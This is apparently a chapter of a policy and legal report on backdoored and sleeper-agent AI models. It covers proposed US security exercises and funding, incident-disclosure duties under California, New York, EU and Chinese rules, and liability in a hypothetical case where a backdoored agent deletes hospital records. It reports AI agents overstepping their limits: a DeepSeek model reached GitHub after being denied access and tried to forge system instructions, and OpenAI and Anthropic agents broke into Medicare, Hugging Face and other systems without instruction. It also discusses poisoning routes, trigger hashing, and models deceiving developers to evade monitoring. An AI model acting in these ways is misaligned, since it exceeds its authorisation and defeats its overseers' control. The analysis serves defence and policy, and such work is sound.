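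Meanwhile, the FASCSA order still applies to contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids using excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". Lawyers are unsure whether this covers tools that serve the whole company, such as an accounting tool that uses Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

### Banerjee and Aarne's four recommendations

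Excluding suppliers does not help anyone find a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to improve AI developers' defences instead, and make four recommendations.

Attack exercises would come first. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private security companies, given various levels of access, would try to poison models. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year and a few more in the second. By the third year, exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The exercises would reveal weak access controls and careless data handling, and might show how much help an insider would need, but they would not reveal existing backdoors.

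Banerjee and Aarne also admit that they do not know how to run a realistic attack on pre-training in these exercises, because the poison has to survive all the later training and a successful attack could force a developer to start again. They would use separate test systems to avoid ruining a real model, which is prudent but leaves one of their two main routes of attack largely untested. They would keep the results classified and share only anonymised lessons, so customers would not learn which developers had done badly.

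Their second recommendation is for voluntary NIST security standards with three levels of protection.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 experienced professionals with up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion |

The standards would include signed checkpoints, data records and approval by more than one person before deployment. They could stop someone from swapping or editing weights, and could make an attack by an insider much harder. A stranger who poisons public web pages needs almost no money and never enters the developer's systems, so a scale based on the attacker's budget is a poor measure of protection against that attack. Developers would bear most of the burden. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of the controls would slow developers'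 work, and call for research to make the controls easier to use.

The third proposal is a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks. If one company found poisoned documents in a code repository, the others could search their own data the same day. The companies would need legal protection, because competition law might not clearly allow them to share details of attacks on their models. The centre should cost fairly little to run compared with training a model, but companies may hesitate to report their own failures to competitors.

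The AI Action Plan had already called for an information-sharing centre for critical industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want it to include the companies that develop AI as well. In March 2026, eight months after the plan, FDD was still urging the cyber defence agency CISA to launch the centre.

The last recommendation is for three government research programmes, on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody can fully trust. They would not catch any subverted models at first, but TrojAI ended with large language models still an unsolved problem, so the first programme is clearly needed. The AI Action Plan recommended a related programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and robustness. The recommendation does not itself fund that programme or single out backdoors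 as part of it.

### Miyazono's $250 million pilot

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, Miyazono calls for a larger and faster effort. The Defense and Commerce departments would set up an AI Security Office with $250 million for a pilot. One group of contractors would attack American AI companies and another would defend them. Miyazono models the plan on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which government hackers exposed serious weaknesses in military networks. Banerjee and Aarne also cite it.

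By day 60, the office would commit most of the money, $185 million, by signing 14 contracts of $10 million each for attackers and defenders and three of $15 million each for secure computing facilities. The whole pilot would cost 25 times CAISI's yearly budget, or roughly as much as a developer can spend on a single leading model.

The most useful part of the plan is a test that Banerjee and Aarne hesitate to run. The attackers would place harmless but detectable poison in real sources of training data, and the defenders would try to find it. Published experiments have mostly used small models and data the researchers assembled themselves. Miyazono's test could show how much poison gets past a large developer's filters, and whether a backdoor survives everything the developer does afterwards. It would be weaker evidence about insiders who poison private data, though the attackers would also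 try to break into the companies' systems.

The timetable looks too short. The attackers would begin on day 60 and demonstrate poisoning in released models by day 180, which gives a developer four months to collect the poisoned pages, train on them, finish its safety work and release the model. Pre-training alone can take months. A negative result on day 180 might therefore mean either that the filters worked or that no new model had used the data yet.

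Miyazono justifies the cost partly by claiming that no strategies are known for detecting or preventing sleeper agents. That was too strong even in 2025, since TrojAI's teams had been building detectors for years, and Microsoft's scanner has since found planted triggers in small language models. He is more convincing when he argues that TrojAI addressed the right problem but on too small a scale and without working closely with the companies that build leading models. Very few of its test models were large language models.

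Miyazono presents his office as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan's call for research on interpretability, control and robustness, though neither the plan nor the White House accord of September 2026 set it up. The accord's outside auditors could do some of the defenders' work, but under the reported terms nobody is assigned to attack a developer's training data to test the defences.

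## Duties to disclose hidden behaviours and incidents

The law often lets whoever finds a hidden behaviour in a model decide whom to tell. Suppose a bank discovers that its coding model leaves out a password check whenever a file mentions the bank's internal software. Several laws may require a report to a government if thieves have already used the gap. Until someone uses it, few laws require the bank or the developer to warn anyone, even though other customers may be running the same model.

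### California and New York

In September 2025 California passed a reporting law for developers of the largest models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
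- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
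- The model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Until someone is harmed, the law counts only deception of the developer, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion spares developers from reporting every successful experiment, but such tests are among the most likely ways to discover a hidden behaviour. Most backdoors would not qualify anyway. SilentCall's agents hid the theft of credentials from their users, not from a developer. If a white-box scan finds a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger, no deception has happened yet. And if a chief executive ordered a secret loyalty built into a model, lawyers could argue about whether the model had deceived "the developer".

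A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report, and the maximum fine is $1 million. This is a weak incentive to report, because a developer that finds poison in its pre-training data might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to retrain the model from scratch.

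SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and this rule may help more before harm occurs. A developer that knew of a dangerous backdoor and published a reassuring system card could break the rule even if nobody ever used the trigger. An honest developer whose tests had missed the backdoor would not break it, because the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

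New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions with a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, so they cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging an investigation. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

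Even under a law that clearly covered backdoors, a scanner alarm alone would hardly justify a "reasonable belief". Where backdoors are rare, nearly all alarms are false, as the hosting-site example showed. An alarm would justify that belief if it were accompanied by a trigger that worked every time.

The original developer of an open-weight model may know nothing about an altered copy. When Hochul signed the first version of the act in December 2025, she wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The fine-tuner knows more, but will rarely have used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer with a duty to report.

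### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) to report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets deadlines for the general-purpose models. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

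The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A later report must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs that led to the harm, so in a backdoor case the EU's AI Office would normally receive the input that triggers the backdoor. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

The code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. An untriggered backdoor in a released model fits this definition fairly well. A near miss can oblige a company that signed the code to update its Model Report, the document that explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. But the code allows a "reasonable" time to write the update, and the company then has five business days after approving it internally to send it to the AI Office. A company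 could therefore know about a backdoor for weeks before any fixed deadline applied.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies the methods of ordinary software security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe incidents in products sold in the EU. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out a timetable that starts with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. Manufacturers file both through a single online platform, described in the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

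Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An untriggered backdoor does not meet this definition. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting duty does not cover a flaw the manufacturer finds and patches before anyone exploits it.

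"Severe incident" is broader, because it includes events that could damage a product's ability to protect data or functions. If an intruder edited a company's stored weights, as in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, the break-in might be reportable before anyone used the trigger. Compass Security adds that an incident confined to a development environment is relevant only if it could compromise products in use. A developer that caught the altered weights before release would probably have nothing to report.

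Whether a model is a "product" depends on how the company supplies it. In SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), the term includes software, components sold separately, and any remote processing that the product needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. A coding program that relies on its maker's cloud-based model probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that people use only through a website does.

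Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting deadline, so companies cannot avoid the duty by ignoring outside warnings. It adds that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. This could matter for old models, which people may run for years after the developer stops supporting them.

A separate duty in the act comes closer to covering untriggered backdoors. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maker and fix the problem, even if no one has exploited it. The component could be an open-weight model inside a larger product. This duty applies from December 2027, along with the other main product rules, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Its weakness is that the maker may have planted the backdoor. A manufacturer that suspects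 this could also notify ENISA or a national response team, since the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* lets anyone voluntarily report any vulnerability to them.

### China

China requires companies to tell the authorities about serious incidents, but not the public. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, describes China's 2025 cybersecurity incident rules in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. Rules from 2021 give makers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry. The 2021 rules also generally forbid researchers to publish a flaw before the maker has provided a fix, so they could keep researchers from disclosing a flaw in a model that nobody can fix for a very long time.

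Colville cites Z.ai as an example of how this control affects AI companies. Z.ai kept a public list of vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found in other software, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that state databases will publish future findings.

Chinese developers voluntarily disclose some misbehaviour by their models in technical papers. DeepSeek reported that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. But Colville warns against treating such papers as a reliable system for reporting incidents, because each company decides what to include and the government can overrule it.

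The table compares the rules. The last column is an interpretation of their wording, because no regulator or court has applied any of them to a backdoored model.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does an untriggered backdoor count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in an emergency | Only if the model has deceived its developer and this shows a higher catastrophic risk |
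| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; another authority in an emergency | Same as California |
| EU code of practice, serious incidents | Awareness of the model's involvement in serious harm or a breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Probably not |
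| EU code of practice, Model Report | Reasonable grounds to doubt that the risks are still acceptable | A "reasonable" time, then five business days | AI Office | Probably, as a near miss |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incident reporting | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | ENISA and a national response team | Only if a break-in that planted it is a severe incident |
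| Cyber Resilience Act, components (from December 2027) | Discovery of a vulnerability in a component | On discovery | The component's maker | Yes, if the model is a component |
| China, incident rules (2025) | Serious cybersecurity incident | Varies | State authorities | Unlikely |
| China, vulnerability rules (2021) | Discovery of a flaw in a network product | Two days | Industry ministry | Possibly |

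### When there is no patch

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and both sides publish the details on an agreed date, often about 90 days later. The delay gives users a chance to install the patch before attackers learn about the flaw.

This works fairly well for a closed model. The developer can switch every customer to an earlier version within hours, or block inputs that contain the trigger. The developer of an open-weight model can replace the file on its own page, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working unchanged. Fine-tuned versions may be circulating under other names, and their users may not know which model they came from. The "Sleeper Agents" experiment also showed that retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor.

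The lack of a patch also affects the legal deadlines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. If regulators did not accept a filter or a withdrawal as a corrective measure, the final report on a backdoored model might never be due. The EU code is better here because it requires the company to keep sending updates until the incident is resolved.

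Publishing the trigger would let companies search their logs for it, but anyone else could then use it against the remaining copies of the model. A developer could instead publish only the trigger's hash, so that companies could check their inputs without being told the phrase. For a short trigger, this would be almost as bad as publishing the phrase, because a graphics processor that computes ten billion hashes a second could check all 2.8 trillion possible eight-character triggers in under five minutes. Trying each of them once on the model, at a thousand a second, would take about 89 years. Hashes would also miss partial triggers, which Microsoft found are often enough to activate a backdoor.

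A warning can be useful without revealing the trigger. It can name the affected model, list the hashes of the bad files, describe the harmful behaviour and tell users to stop using the model. Someone with a clean copy of the model could still compare its weights with those of the affected version and perhaps recover the trigger, so withholding it mainly delays its discovery.

The CVE programme already identifies such warnings for software by giving each publicly known flaw a number that companies can search for in their own records. Planted backdoors can qualify, as did the one in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool (CVE-2024-3094). Model backdoors fit less easily because a CVE record normally lists the affected versions of a product, while a backdoored model may have hundreds of descendants with different names and hashes. It is also hard to say when an undesirable tendency becomes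 a flaw. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 found only a modest rise in vulnerable code with the Tibet prompt, and it is far from obvious that this should get a CVE number.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system designed for AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may affect. Sharing reports would be particularly helpful with data poisoning, because several companies may have trained on the same poisoned web page.

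The EU code contains a limited version of the legal protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data and not using their findings to make threats. A signatory normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. It can ask for longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk, and a working trigger for a widely used open-weight model would be a good reason to ask.

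### The DeepSeek R1 poisoning

These procedures played little part in the disclosure of the backdoor reportedly placed in DeepSeek R1. Pliny the Liberator, who planted it, disclosed it in *Poison in the Pipeline*, an account written with Figueroa. Banerjee and Aarne, who cite that account, do not make clear whether anyone warned DeepSeek or a government first, or whether DeepSeek changed the model afterwards.

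A more cautious attacker would have kept quiet, and then the discovery would have depended on DeepSeek or an outside tester. Even if today's rules had applied in 2025, they would probably not have required a report. R1 is too small for the American state laws. According to DeepSeek, R1's base model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, that comes to

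6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

which is about a thirtieth of the threshold in California and New York. There was also no reported death, injury or large financial loss.

The Cyber Resilience Act would also be hard to apply. Using the trigger on one's own downloaded copy would not count as active exploitation, because the system's owner has given permission. Using it on DeepSeek's own service might count, if the user was malicious and the service was part of a product. China's vulnerability rules are perhaps the most likely to apply, but a report under them would have gone to the Chinese government, and foreign users of R1 might never have heard about it.

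### OpenAI's Medicare incident

Months can pass between an incident and its disclosure, even when the developer eventually works out what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a system belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Nobody had planted a backdoor in the agent or authorised it to do this. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September.

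Based on the dates, the whole delay lasted between 72 and 101 days. At least 32 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and between 10 and 40 passed afterwards. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, or a five-day deadline like the EU code's for a cybersecurity breach, would have expired before 10 September, whichever day in August OpenAI found out. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline like California's only if it had found out on or after 26 August.

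These comparisons are hypothetical for the American laws, because unauthorised access that causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage is a critical safety incident only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the definition requires. Colville points out that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees public disclosure either.

Every deadline here starts when the developer learns something, so only better monitoring, not shorter deadlines, could have shortened the first part of the delay. A backdoor could make that part much longer, because a bank whose login page lacks a check has no reason to suspect the model that wrote the page.

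### Insiders who know of a planted behaviour

An employee who knows about a planted behaviour can make it far easier to detect. If they know the trigger, they can demonstrate in a few minutes what ten million tests without the trigger would miss. But they may have signed a confidentiality agreement and have good reason to fear losing their job. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, cites the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, whose signatories complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks.

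SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. The protection does not cover disclosures to the press.

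An engineer who prepares training data and notices odd examples may fall outside this group. Contractors are also excluded, because the legislature removed them from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but they must reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. This requirement could be hard to meet when reporting a secret loyalty, because it may be unclear which law the person who planted it has broken.

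Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Directors and officers receive quarterly summaries, except for those accused in the report. Excluding the accused is a sensible precaution against a backdoor ordered by an executive, though the people who run the channel may still depend on that executive for their jobs.

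If an employee sues over retaliation, they must show that their disclosure probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This favours the employee more than an ordinary civil case would. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

Whistleblower protection is less consistent elsewhere. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. The code of practice lists not retaliating against staff only as an example of a healthy attitude to risk. Colville found that many Chinese AI companies have no whistleblower policy.

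### Confidential or public reports

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws. Their agencies will instead publish yearly summaries that do not name the companies, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

The main reason for confidentiality is that a collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, calls the EU's new registry an "extraordinary target" for this reason and explains that authorities can delay passing reports on. For backdoored open-weight models, the danger could last for years because no patch can make the information obsolete.

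Companies may also report sooner and more candidly if their rivals and customers will not see the reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company's lawyers may still worry about how a report would look as evidence in a lawsuit.

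Public reports reach people who can act on them, including the companies that use the model. A regulator that receives a confidential report cannot remove the model from the computers of thousands of companies it has never heard of. An annual summary that omits the model's name will not help those companies either, since they need the name within days. Publicity also makes it harder for officials to conceal a flaw, whether to protect a favoured company or to exploit the flaw themselves.

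Victims sometimes make an incident public before the developer does. Colville notes that the public first learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from the company itself, not from OpenAI. Victims are less likely to reveal a backdoor, because they may never connect a theft with the model.

The two arguments mostly concern different information. Users need the affected model's name, its file hashes and advice on what to do, and a government could publish these as soon as someone had confirmed the backdoor. Details of the trigger and how the backdoor was planted could go to a small group of testers and affected developers, perhaps through the information-sharing centre that Banerjee and Aarne propose. A fixed limit on secrecy, like the EU code's 30 business days, would at least require officials to justify any longer delay.

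## Liability under existing law

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, and a stranger fine-tunes a copy to work with medical records. The stranger also plants a backdoor that activates on 1 June 2027. A hosting site offers the copy as a free download. In January 2027 a software firm builds an agent on it and sells the agent to a hospital, which uses it to clean up duplicate patient files. On 1 June the agent deletes the hospital's records. A doctor who can no longer see the record of a patient's allergy gives her a drug that injures her. The patient loses $1 million in medical costs and earnings, and the hospital loses $4 million through cancelled operations and the cost of restoring its data.

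The stranger is plainly to blame, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The patient and the hospital will therefore seek compensation from the developer, the host and the software firm, and the patient may also sue the hospital. None of the court rulings discussed below concerned a backdoored model, so one can only predict how courts would apply them to this case. American rules also vary by state.

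### The person who planted the backdoor

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes making data unavailable. The offence fits someone who plants a backdoor in a model well. Arguing that model weights are only numbers would probably not help the defendant, because the law covers "information" as well as programs. An offender who recklessly causes serious injury in this way faces up to 20 years in prison.

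Other parts of the CFAA cover access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner allowed. They would be hard to apply here because the hospital gave the agent permission to enter its records system, and PYMNTS notes that recent precedent has narrowed the law's scope. The damage offence is the better charge because the hospital never authorised the damage.

Prosecutors would still have to connect the upload to a person and prove intent. The best evidence would probably be the poisoned training examples, if investigators could find them on the planter's computer. The hospital could also sue the planter under the CFAA, which allows civil claims when losses reach $5,000 in a year or the damage interferes with medical care.

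ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court in 2024 over alleged sabotage. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports the company's allegation that he deliberately attacked the infrastructure it used to train a large language model. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said he had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that it dismissed him in August.

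Both reports predate any judgment, so these are only ByteDance's claims. The alleged tampering also differs from a backdoor. It disrupted a research project, and ByteDance said it had not affected official projects or other business. The developer was the victim and knew whom to sue, and the reports mention no injured customer who might have sought compensation from ByteDance. Even so, few former interns could pay $1.1 million, let alone the $5 million that the patient and the hospital lost.

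### When an agent breaks in without instructions

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American lawyers began to debate whether a company can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act through an agent that nobody told to attack. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the law would probably prohibit the reported actions, such as using compromised credentials, if a human had done them. But no individual operator directed the agents. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a rogue agent may have no malicious purpose and may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish raise the same question in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) about Anthropic's models, which gained access to three organisations' systems.

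One argument for liability compares an AI agent to an employee. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the view that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee of the company had broken into Hugging Face. The comparison is difficult to apply because a court can attribute an employee's state of mind to the employer, but the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person with intentions of its own. A court would probably look for intent among the people who built or ran the agent.

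The staff running the test may have had no criminal intent. Just Security explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require a defendant to act "knowingly", meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some require a defendant to act "willfully", intending to do something the law forbids. Staff who believed they were running a sealed test would meet neither standard. The case against them would be much stronger if they had watched the agent attack an outside company and let it continue.

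Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now and called for changes to the law. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), so a government case remains possible.

Much of this debate does not arise in the hospital case because a person intended the damage. The developer, the host and the software firm did not know about the trigger, so they did not intend the damage. That would change if, for example, the host received proof of the backdoor and kept offering the file. The CFAA also excludes civil claims for negligent design or manufacture of software, so the hospital couldn't use it to sue a careless company.

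Florida prosecutors are examining a different basis for holding a developer criminally responsible. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes the state attorney general's investigation of OpenAI over a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location. Because the investigation concerns answers from OpenAI's own service, it would be of little help in a case against a developer if a third party had altered the developer's clean model.

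### Negligence in American courts

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A duty normally exists when careless conduct would create a foreseeable risk of physical harm. A firm that sells software for patient records can easily foresee that losing those records might injure someone. Foreseeability is harder to show for a developer that released a general-purpose model to the public.

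If hacking incidents involving AI agents become more frequent, claimants will find it easier to argue that companies should have foreseen them, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The same argument should be easier to make about backdoors, because researchers have published many experiments on them since January 2024.

Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

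B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. In the hospital case L is $5 million. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor that would do this much damage, and a scanner catches 88% of them, as Microsoft's did with one test backdoor. Scanning the model then prevents an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.88 × $5 million, or $440. If the scan and any follow-up cost $2,000, the firm was not careless to skip it.

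The firm could instead have required a person to approve mass deletions, which would also have protected against ordinary errors and hijacked agents. If those risks together have a 1% chance of wiping the records, and human approval would prevent 90% of such losses, the expected saving is $45,000. Courts rarely make this calculation explicitly, and every figure here except the 88% is invented. But lawyers for the patient would probably do better to challenge the agent's permissions than the firm's failure to scan. Written security standards can support their argument about what reasonable care required.

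The patient also has to prove that the deletion caused her injury, which usually means showing a probability above 50%. Let p₁ be the chance of such an injury without the records and p₀ the chance with them. If missing records never prevent an injury, the probability that they caused this one is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Rates of 5% and 2% give 60%, which is enough, but rates of 3% and 2% give only 33%. This patient has better evidence than averages, because the deleted file recorded her allergy to the drug that injured her.

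The software firm will argue that the crime of the person who planted the backdoor broke the chain of causation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, rejects this argument when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of such an act. For example, a locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. If the firm was careless because it ran an anonymous stranger's model with the power to delete patient files, sabotage by that stranger is one of the risks it should have guarded against.

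The patient may not need to explain how the model works. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios. She argues that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court could draw a similar inference if a records agent deleted a hospital's records.

Lior thinks leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contribute to harm. In this case the developer looks less responsible than the others because its own model was clean. It could perhaps have signed its files, but the software firm deliberately chose a modified copy, so a signature would have made little difference. The host would be more exposed to liability if users had warned it about the file and it had done nothing.

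The hospital owes the patient a duty of its own. A jury could find the hospital careless if it kept no backups or had no procedure for working without the system. In most states that finding would not defeat the patient's claim against the software firm, but it would reduce the hospital's own recovery. If the jury put 30% of the blame on the hospital, a $4 million recovery for the hospital would typically fall to $2.8 million.

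The hospital may not recover even that, because under the economic-loss rule a claimant generally can't use negligence law to recover money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Cancelled operations look like purely financial loss. The hospital would reply that the deleted records were its property and that their destruction caused the cancellations. American courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether data loss counts as property damage. If the hospital loses this point, it will have to rely mostly on its contract.

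### AI as a product in American courts

Under product liability law, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts hesitated for decades to apply this rule to software because they associated products with physical objects. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

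Florida is still an important testing ground. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* discusses recent cases there and the state's own lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which he calls the first of its kind led by a state. These disputes concern chatbots' effects on their users. The hospital's claim is easier in one respect, because deleting a file is an action with a physical consequence and has little to do with free speech.

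The patient could claim either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, regardless of how much care the maker took. The software firm intended its agent to preserve records, but the agent destroyed them. The firm would answer that every copy of the agent is identical, so nothing went wrong in manufacturing. To establish a design defect, the patient would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That design could be an agent that cannot permanently delete files.

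A seller of a finished product is generally also liable for defective components, so the software firm can't avoid liability just by blaming the model. The original developer has a good defence, because the defect did not exist in the model it released. Courts usually treat a hospital as a provider of services, not a seller of the products it uses.

The host's position is less settled. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold through its site. But Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the customer's money, while the host here only offered a free file. The host could also cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something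 Harmful?* predicts that the Supreme Court will eventually hear cases on generative AI. It analyzes what models write, and whether a file of weights also counts as "information" under Section 230 is a separate question.

### What the contracts allow

The software firm may have promised in its contract with the hospital that the agent would work as described and contain no malicious code. If so, the hospital can sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness, and the economic-loss rule does not bar the claim. But software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, sometimes at a year's fees. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year, it could recover only 5% of its $4 million loss under such a cap. Many courts refuse to enforce caps after gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, but choosing a bad model might not count as either.

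The software firm will find it difficult to pass the loss on. Open-weight licences commonly provide a model "as is", with no warranty, and a free download gives the firm little to sue over. The firm could sue whoever planted the backdoor for fraud, if it can find them, but it has no solvent supplier to sue. A liability cap in the hospital's contract does not bind the patient, who never signed it, so the firm faces the patient's full claim.

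### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It therefore applies to the agent that the software firm started selling in January 2027. If the developer released the original model before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive still governs that model, and lawyers have long argued about whether the 1985 directive covers software.

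The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes most of that doubt. It defines products to include software, and its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles) extend this to AI systems and to software accessed through the cloud. The Directive excludes "information", such as e-books and mere source code. A developer could argue that a file of weights alone is also only information, but this would not help the software firm, because its agent is clearly a working program.

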